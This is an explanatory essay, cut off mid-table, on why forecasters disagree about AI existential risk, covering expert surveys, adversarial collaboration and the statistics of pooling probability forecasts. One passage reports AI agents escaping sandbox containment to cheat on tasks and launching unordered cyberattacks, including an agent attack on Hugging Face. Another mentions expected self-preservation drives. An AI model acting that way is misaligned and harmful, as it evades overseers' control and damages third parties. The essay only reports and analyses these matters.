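# Adversarial collaboration and consensus aggregation as ways to handle disagreement about AI risk

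## What do the two camps disagree about?

Forecasters and AI researchers disagree widely about the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People have tried to deal with this disagreement in two broad ways. Consensus aggregation combines many people's judgments into one group estimate or agreed statement. Adversarial collaboration asks opponents to work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

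In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that at the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the median member of the concerned group put it at 25%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.0000001% (one in a billion) to 3% among the skeptics, and from 4% to 65% in the concerned group.

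The organisers picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the camps doesn't show how common either view is. The skeptics had all given less than 1% to AI-caused extinction in an earlier forecasting tournament, and the organisers expected everyone in the concerned group to give more than 10% to existential catastrophe. The camps are also less distinct and less uniform than the medians suggest. The most worried skeptic's estimate was one percentage point below that of the least worried member of the concerned group, and the highest estimate among the skeptics was thirty million times the lowest.

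Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The definition of existential catastrophe matters a lot here. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an event as one if humanity goes extinct or suffers an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million, in either case for at least a million consecutive years. The collapse has to begin before 2100. World output in 2022 was around $100 trillion and the population about eight billion, so the threshold is very high. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not meet it if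 the survivors rebuilt within a few thousand years.

A future in which AI systems took control of the world but left most people alive would also not count as a catastrophe in this forecast. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely could therefore give a low forecast and still be alarmed. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast partly because they shifted some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover".

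The dispute persists under a looser definition. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The skeptics evidently consider mass death much more likely than extinction. The ratio between the camps' estimates falls from 250 to about 30, but the gap in percentage points widens.

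### Skeptical of what?

The skeptics in this group mostly did not doubt AI progress. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two camps disagree about what will happen once powerful AI exists. The probability a person gives to catastrophe in a world with powerful AI can be at most their overall probability of catastrophe divided by their probability of powerful AI. Someone who gives 90% to powerful AI and 0.1% to catastrophe can therefore give at most 0.11% to catastrophe in a world that has powerful AI by 2100 (0.001 / 0.90). For someone with the concerned group's two medians, the maximum is about 28% (0.25 / 0.88). This is only an illustration, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but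 agreement about AI progress removes practically none of the gap between the camps.

The agreement also has limits. The definition covers only cognitive work, and some skeptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

The concerned camp argues that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and that AI much more capable than people would put humanity in the mammals' position. The skeptics argue that the world usually changes slowly, and they put little trust in long chains of theoretical argument about the future. But several of them objected to being called skeptics. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently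 to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high".

### The dispute in 2026

Three years later, people still hold both views and state them more loudly. On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considers the risk from current systems low. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, so it is hard to compare with the 25% from 2023. But it implies a risk of at least 10% by 2100, which puts Hubinger firmly in the concerned camp.

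Two weeks later Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, addressed the UN Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes the dangers as "real and imminent" but acknowledges that the future "remains uncertain and debated". Bengio named loss of control of AI as one of three global threats, along with catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power, but gave no probability for any of them.

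Yann LeCun, who shared that Turing Award, said in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the same kind of evidence, Bengio sees early loss of control, while LeCun sees bad engineering that competent people could prevent. Bengio told the Security Council about AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched cyberattacks that nobody ordered. LeCun was asked about such incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He replied that the agents were doing what people had asked and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

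The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is closer to the skeptics of 2023. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), written the day after Hubinger's post, he accepts that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day. But he doubts that machines want to take over, now or soon, and complains that nobody has carefully explained how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. He does worry about AI, mainly about the power that a few companies are gathering, and thinks that talk of extinction has helped them gather it.

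Each side also has an explanation for the other's beliefs. LeCun speaks of "paranoia" and of an agenda among followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. In an October 2026 essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio attributes his own years of playing down the danger to motivated reasoning, in which people believe what lets them keep doing work they love. Both explanations may be partly true, but neither helps an outsider decide who is right.

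### What a probability means for something that happens at most once

It is fair to ask what a skeptic's 0.1% or a concerned researcher's 25% refers to. Anyone can check a coin's 50% chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but no one can rerun the twenty-first century to check these estimates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as the roughly 0.0004 probability that a radium atom decays within a year. The physical concept is little help with AI. In its frequentist version, a probability is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election, about which a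 strict frequentist can say nothing rigorous. Other philosophers think a single event can have its own physical chance, called a propensity. Even if they are right, forecasters have no way to measure it for an event like this one.

That leaves confidence and evidence. A forecaster who writes 25% reports a degree of confidence, and others can argue about whether the evidence supports it. The usual way to make that confidence precise is a bet. Someone who is 25% sure of an event should pay up to 25 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens. A bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect. More generally, according to the notes to the Stanford entry, a bet on something unverifiable cannot reveal a person's probability for it.

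Some critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that people should stop using these numbers to make policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class of similar drivers whose accidents are on record, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. AI catastrophe, they say, has neither a reference class nor a reliable model, so estimates of its probability are "feelings dressed up as numbers". This objection alone applies equally to estimates of 0.1% and 25%, although Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most forecasters' estimates are too high.

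Scott Alexander defends numerical probability estimates in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander argues that everyone accepts sentences like "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and that a percentage is the same kind of statement with a finer scale. A percentage doesn't imply that the speaker knows a lot, since a person can be 50% sure of heads with a fair coin or with one biased in an unknown direction. Alexander also points to forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. A weaker step in the essay is the claim that somebody who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That figure depends on counting two possibilities, and if the possibilities are extinction, collapse and neither, the same reasoning gives a third to each.

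Alexander has the better argument about whether numbers help people communicate. Without them, the skeptic at one in a billion and the skeptic at 3% would both have said "very unlikely", and nobody would have noticed that they disagreed. But Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about how much authority the numbers deserve. A good record on elections and wars is weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast about 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions no more than two years ahead. It seems best to treat 0.1% and 25% as precise reports of loosely held opinions.

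### What it would mean to resolve the disagreement

People who want to "resolve" the dispute can want different things. Some may want the two sides' views to move closer together. That is valuable if evidence or argument causes it, but people also converge out of deference or fatigue, and a group can settle on an estimate of 5% without learning anything.

A minister or a foundation may want only one usable number, and producing one doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The average of the two medians is about 12.6%, which is far from both the median skeptic's estimate and the median concerned participant's.

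Another possible aim is to find exactly where the two sides disagree, that is, which question they answer differently and which piece of evidence would change one side's view but not the other's. Researchers use the term "crux" for a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Even if both camps found their cruxes and kept their original forecasts, an observer would understand the dispute better.

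Four methods are in use. In a survey, researchers collect estimates separately and combine them with a rule such as the mean or median. In a Delphi panel, anonymous experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so others can read the price as a probability. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would count for each side. Surveys and markets yield a number. Delphi organisers usually hope the experts' views will move closer together as well, and adversarial collaborators look for cruxes.

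No one can score any of the four directly on the question itself, because extinction would leave no one to do the scoring, and under the 2023 definition a collapse would take a million years to confirm. Survival would be only weak evidence for the skeptic. Suppose that an observer initially finds the 0.1% and 25% forecasts equally credible, and that 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The skeptic gave survival a 99.9% chance and the concerned forecaster gave it 75%, so the observer should now favour the skeptic by about 57 to 43.

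Track records on other questions don't easily fill this gap, because they are weak evidence of how accurately someone forecasts very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds perfectly, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score better. The figure is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, a rough calculation gives something like a hundred thousand forecasts, which is still far more than any human forecaster will ever make.

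## What do expert surveys report, and how firm are the numbers?

A survey is the simplest way to turn many opinions about AI risk into one number. A famous example is the 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity that headlines attributed to researchers in January 2024. Objections soon followed, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The figure came from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It falls between the estimates of the two camps of 2023, the median skeptic's 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%.

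### How AI Impacts arrived at 5%

Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. In October 2023 they wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. They offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they answered. People who publish AI research may not be good forecasters, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents.

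To keep the survey short, they gave each respondent a random selection of questions, including one of three about extinction.

| What AI might cause extinction or similar through | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

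All three questions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than the definition Rosenberg and colleagues used, since it could include an AI takeover that most people survive. Headlines about wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what respondents had said. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which responds to critics of the survey, Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low.

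The reported figure also depends on which average is used. On the first question the mean was more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Both are correct summaries, but neither shows how widely the replies varied. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. On a separate question about the overall effects of advanced AI, one in ten gave at least 25% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, which would have put them at or above the median of the concerned camp.

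About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists likewise gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts has found a median of 5% on at least one question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in every published round of its survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Forecasts of timing changed much more. The combined forecast in 2022 gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a year later that date was 2047. The median answers on extinction did not change, which suggests that people's views about when powerful AI will arrive have little to do with how dangerous they expect it to be. On the broader question of extremely bad outcomes, the share of respondents giving a chance of 10% or more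 fell from 48% to 38%.

Grace ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 still said the results would come "soon". The 2023 answers are now three years old and predate most of the AI systems that people argue about today.

### Small changes in wording

The answers to the second question in the table are a reason to be cautious about using these numbers. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. But the people who were asked the narrower question gave answers with a higher median and mean.

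Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the groups should have held similar views. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to put down to chance. The medians differed in the same way in 2022. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story can seem more likely than a general one that includes it. Here the specific story probably made the danger easier to picture.

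Wording had even larger effects on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Respondents asked about "tasks" put the even-chance date at 2047, and those asked about "occupations" put it at 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Forecasts also depended on whether respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, or received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For tasks, the even-chance date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second.

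For these questions, the researchers fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require further judgement calls. The extinction figures avoid this problem because each respondent gave a single probability.

In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". This is the most damaging evidence about wording, though it doesn't come from AI researchers. If they reacted the same way, we could learn almost nothing from the 5% figure.

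In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely all to have meant something tiny. This is a good answer to the idea that people round up, but it doesn't address the possibility that many respondents had no settled probability and made one up to suit the form. Giving the lightning example to a random half of the next round's respondents would be an easy way to test this.

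### The people who did not reply

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. That is a respectable rate, since a review of 199 surveys cited by AI Impacts suggests about 10% for an invitation list of this size, but the sample could still be biased. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce a letter they sent more than a decade earlier, inviting the hundred most cited people in AI to take a survey. They warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No large survey since has come close to that standard.

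Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Respondents in academia and industry gave the same median for extinction, so the low response rate from industry probably matters little.

Critics have also suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. Grace's best reply is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few left on reaching the risk questions. Grace calculates that the median would stay at 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the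 question had been among the least worried people in the sample.

The opinions of people who did not respond are unknown, and they could change the median. In the sample, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. By a rough calculation, if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. The checks on age, citations and workplace can't rule out that difference of about nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents.

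A weaker claim holds however large the non-response bias is. About 1,560 respondents gave 5% or more, so at least one in twelve of all the researchers invited held that view, even if every non-respondent would have said zero. Grace says a main reason for running the survey was that people used to claim, falsely, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

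An estimate of AI risk, high or low, is less informative if the person giving it doesn't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, rather than giving probabilities, and rated how well they knew various technical terms.

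Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. The first group knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

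Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The abstract also gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

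The safety researchers, who know the terms from their work, shift the results in the same direction. There were very few of them, probably seven, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh. Most had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read a short passage and then rated the statements again. The passage was either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed. That counts against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments, but the test was weak. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and with 87 people divided among four texts, Field could have detected only a large shift.

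The 2023 AI Impacts data are also inconclusive. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little, but Grace and colleagues note that worried people may think about it more. Two of their tables are also inconsistent, since one has 71% of the group that had thought a lot giving over 10% to extremely bad outcomes, while another puts that group's median at 5%.

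Field's most useful result may be that 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That group resembles the skeptics of 2023 who thought a 1% risk was high.

### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 project with the two camps, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys, planned to run for three years, that are meant to map the whole range of expert and public views and the reasons behind them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the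 public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that a 2026 wave was the first to repeat a question from the original wave. Because a panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether they have changed their minds, whereas part of any difference between two AI Impacts rounds may come from having different respondents.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Respondents gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow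 scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The chances by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

This design separates two questions that a single probability combines: how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it would then be. The speed of progress clearly matters to the experts. But the 10% is for a threshold far easier to meet than the death of 60% of humanity, to which the concerned group of 2023 gave 32%. So even assuming rapid progress, the typical LEAP expert is much less worried than the typical member of that group.

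The summary gives only medians for these questions, so a reader can't tell whether most experts answered near 10% or split into a low cluster and a high one. The written reasons are more helpful. In them, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures before the death toll reached 10% of humanity.

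The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the organisers had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The Institute corrected the text after readers noticed the mismatch.

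The three projects differ in how much of the disagreement they let a reader see.

| Survey | Spread of answers | Groups compared | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | Anonymised individual answers | Optimists and pessimists, workplace, region | Open-ended questions for a random subset |
| Field | Averages and standard deviations | Two worldviews, three professions | Short written comments |
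| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and later waves | Pooled distributions in the 2025 report, medians in the 2026 risk summary | Experts, superforecasters, public | Written explanations from high and low forecasters |

### Other recent surveys

Two other surveys from 2026 asked different questions. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign-policy experts what AI and its governance would look like in 2035, and they disagreed about almost everything except that governments are failing to keep up. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% faster. Both results measure preferences about the pace of AI development, not the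 probability of catastrophe. Opinion may well have shifted between the two surveys, but the 2023 survey did not offer "stop" as an answer, so the results are not directly comparable.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a smaller study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI would speed up progress, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to represent a profession, but the pilot was meant to find the points on which experts disagree most.

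## What is lost when forecasts are averaged?

AI Impacts could have reported either 5% or 16.2% from the same 1,321 answers, depending on whether it used the median or the mean. Each is a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one. By 1986, statisticians had proposed so many ways of combining opinions that Genest and Zidek needed a taxonomy to sort them in their review, *Combining Probability Distributions*. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew still find no rule that works on every occasion.

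### Four pooling rules

The mean is a weighted average that gives every forecast equal weight. According to Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, weighted averages are the only rules that meet two reasonable conditions whenever there are more than two possible outcomes. The first is that if everyone agrees, the group's opinion is the shared one. The second is that the group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, which prevents a chair from manipulating it by adding other events to the agenda.

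The median is the middle forecast, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if the number of forecasts is even. Its advantage is that a wild answer or a typing error hardly affects it.

The geometric mean of odds pools n forecasts by multiplying their odds, taking the nth root, and converting the result O back to a probability, O / (1 + O). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The rule uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 99%, the event and its opposite would each get 9.9%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives each 50%.

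The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which barely affects the mean. It has also done well on ordinary questions. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. It narrowly beat them again on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, with an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually changes the result by less than three percentage points, but forecasts of AI catastrophe lie largely outside that range.

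Extremizing is an optional last step that raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. The reason is that a group may collectively have more evidence than any one member, and so should be more confident than its average member.

### One panel, four answers

Rosenberg and colleagues published the final forecasts of their 22 participants, made after eight weeks of discussion. The eleven skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and those of the eleven members of the concerned group ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

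| Pooling rule | Formula | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 11.9% |
| Median | middle value | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 1.2% |
| The same, extremized with a = 1.5 | O^1.5 | 0.13% |

The largest figure is about 90 times the smallest. (The group means in the study's main text give 12.1% instead of 11.9%, because the mean it reports for the concerned group is slightly higher than the mean of the individual forecasts.)

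No participant's forecast was close to the mean. The nearest were 10% and 17.5%, and fourteen of the 22 participants gave forecasts below it. The median falls in the narrow gap between the highest skeptic forecast and the lowest forecast in the concerned group, but only because the organisers recruited eleven people for each side. If they had replaced one skeptic with a concerned person who answered 20%, the median would have been 5.7%.

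The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the lowest forecasts. One skeptic's initial forecast was listed as one in a billion, a typing error for one in a million. Uncorrected, it would have lowered the pooled figure from 1.2% to 0.9%, while the mean and median would have barely changed. Two skeptics gave final forecasts of one in a million. If both had written one in a thousand, the pooled figure would have been 2.2%. Their choice between these two forecasts therefore nearly halves the pooled figure, and no forecaster has a track record that could show they can tell such small risks apart.

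The two camps' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, also give different results depending on how they are pooled. Their mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

### Two disputes with the same average

All of these rules also discard the reasons for a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate one kind of disagreement with two imaginary forecasters. Alice gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and Bob gives 40%. Both expect extinction if AI sets off an enormous economic boom by 2030 (event C), and both consider it almost impossible otherwise. We can add a second pair, Carol and Dan, who also give 1% and 40%.

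| Forecaster | Chance of C | Risk if C happens | Risk if C doesn't happen | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Bob | 44% | 90% | 0.7% | 40% |
| Carol | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Dan | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Each pair has a mean of 20.5% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 7.6%. Any rule that uses only the overall risks gives the same result for every pair, because the two risks are the same in each.

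But the two pairs disagree about different things. Alice and Bob disagree only about whether C will happen. Once they find out, they will both be at 90% or both be below 1%. Carol and Dan agree on how likely C is but disagree about how dangerous the world is with or without it. If C happens, their gap grows from 39 percentage points to 58.5, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.5. They think the two outcomes are equally likely, so they should still expect a gap of 39 points on average. A funder who wanted to settle the first dispute should pay for research on economic growth, but that research would not help settle the second.

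On one event, at least, the real camps resemble Carol and Dan, since both think powerful AI about 90% likely by 2100.

An organiser can keep some of this structure by also asking about C and averaging the probabilities of each combination of outcomes. For Alice and Bob, this gives a risk of 90% with C and 0.3% without, which is roughly what they both think. For Carol and Dan, it gives 31% and 10%, which doesn't match either of their views.

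Averaging can also imply a link between events that no forecaster believes in. Suppose two forecasters both think that a major AI accident and a war between great powers are independent. One gives each event a 10% chance and the other gives each 90%, so their chances that both happen are 1% and 81%, which average to 41%. The average for each event alone is 50%, and two independent events with those chances would both happen only 25% of the time. The averaged forecast therefore implies that war is much more likely if an accident happens, which both forecasters reject. Dietrich and List point out that geometric pooling has the same general problem, and they doubt that a pooling rule should always preserve independence, since a person's probabilities can make two events independent by coincidence.

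### Why averages do well anyway

Despite all this, averages of forecasts are often accurate, and there is a mathematical reason. Score an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For any set of forecasts, the following is always true:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

If there is no catastrophe, the participants' 22 final forecasts have an average squared error of 0.037, and the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.014. The difference, 0.023, is the variance of the forecasts. If there is a catastrophe, both errors are much larger, but the mean forecast's error is still 0.023 lower.

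This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it only compares the mean with the average participant, who may forecast badly. If there is no catastrophe, all fourteen people whose forecasts were below the mean will have been more accurate than it, and even the most worried skeptic's squared error will be about a thirty-fifth of the mean's. For a given mean, more disagreement increases the average individual's error without making the mean more accurate.

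For the mean to get close to the truth, people's errors must partly cancel. Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance s² and that no one is biased in a particular direction. If the errors are independent, the error of the mean of n forecasts has variance s² / n, so 22 people do far better than one. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the variance is instead

s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

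If 22 forecasters' errors each have variance s² and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has variance 0.52 s², about what two independent forecasters would achieve. Adding more people with equally correlated errors could never bring it below 0.5 s².

Forecasters of AI risk probably share many errors. The skeptics in the 2023 project all received the same reading list, which included a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Recruitment for the concerned group began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff. One skeptic doubled their forecast because most of the others' forecasts were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". That may have been sensible for the individual, but averaging the forecasts afterward counts the others' opinions twice.

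Averaging is good at removing noise from judgments about something people have partly observed, but it also can't supply evidence that all the forecasters lack. No one has watched many civilisations build very powerful AI, and if the important facts are unknown to everyone, there is no reason to expect the forecasters' errors to point in different directions and cancel out.

### When people hold different evidence

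When people instead have independent evidence, averaging their forecasts can understate its combined strength. Suppose two doctors both start at 50% on a diagnosis, and each runs a different test that favours it by three to one. Each doctor arrives at 75%, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 75%. But someone who saw both tests would have odds of nine to one, or 90%. For this reason, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when people share the same information, and multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when each person has private information.

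Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, show how much each kind of averaging loses. Suppose you and a friend have the same initial opinion about a coin that may be biased. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses and your friend sees 30 heads in another 100. Together you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which is good evidence that the coin is roughly fair. The mean of your two distributions has one peak near 70% heads and another near 30%, with little probability on a fair coin. Geometric pooling gives the opinion you would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, which correctly favors a roughly fair coin but reflects only half the evidence.

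Extremizing is meant to restore the missing weight. For the two doctors, a power of 2 gives the right answer, since squaring odds of three gives nine. In general, the right power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which nobody can observe directly. On Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 did worse than no extremizing on a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes, while a power of 1.5 did slightly better. A power that would have helped in the past is easy to find, but it may not suit later forecasts. The site's users were underconfident before 2020 and fairly well calibrated for some time afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would have been too strong later.

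A more serious problem for AI risk is that extremizing pushes a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense if people began at 50% and evidence moved them. Suppose two experts give 10% and 20%, based on entirely separate evidence. The combined odds are the product of their odds divided by the odds they started from. If both started at 50%, the combined probability is 2.7%, because each found separate reasons for doubt. If both started at 1%, it is 73%, because each found separate reasons for alarm. We can't tell from the two forecasts alone which calculation is right, and people who argue about AI risk disagree about the starting point as much as anything else. The 0.13% in the table above should therefore carry very little weight.

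### Should one pool before or after new evidence?

Suppose someone pools a panel's forecasts in 2023 and a serious AI incident happens in 2026. They could update the old pooled forecast, or they could ask each panellist for an updated forecast and pool those. Ideally, both methods would give the same answer.

When forecasts are combined by taking the mean, the result depends on whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after averaging. Take the final medians of 0.12% and 20%, and suppose everyone agrees that an incident is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Updating on the incident then means multiplying the odds by ten. Updating each forecast and then averaging gives about 36%, while averaging first and then updating gives about 53%.

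| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
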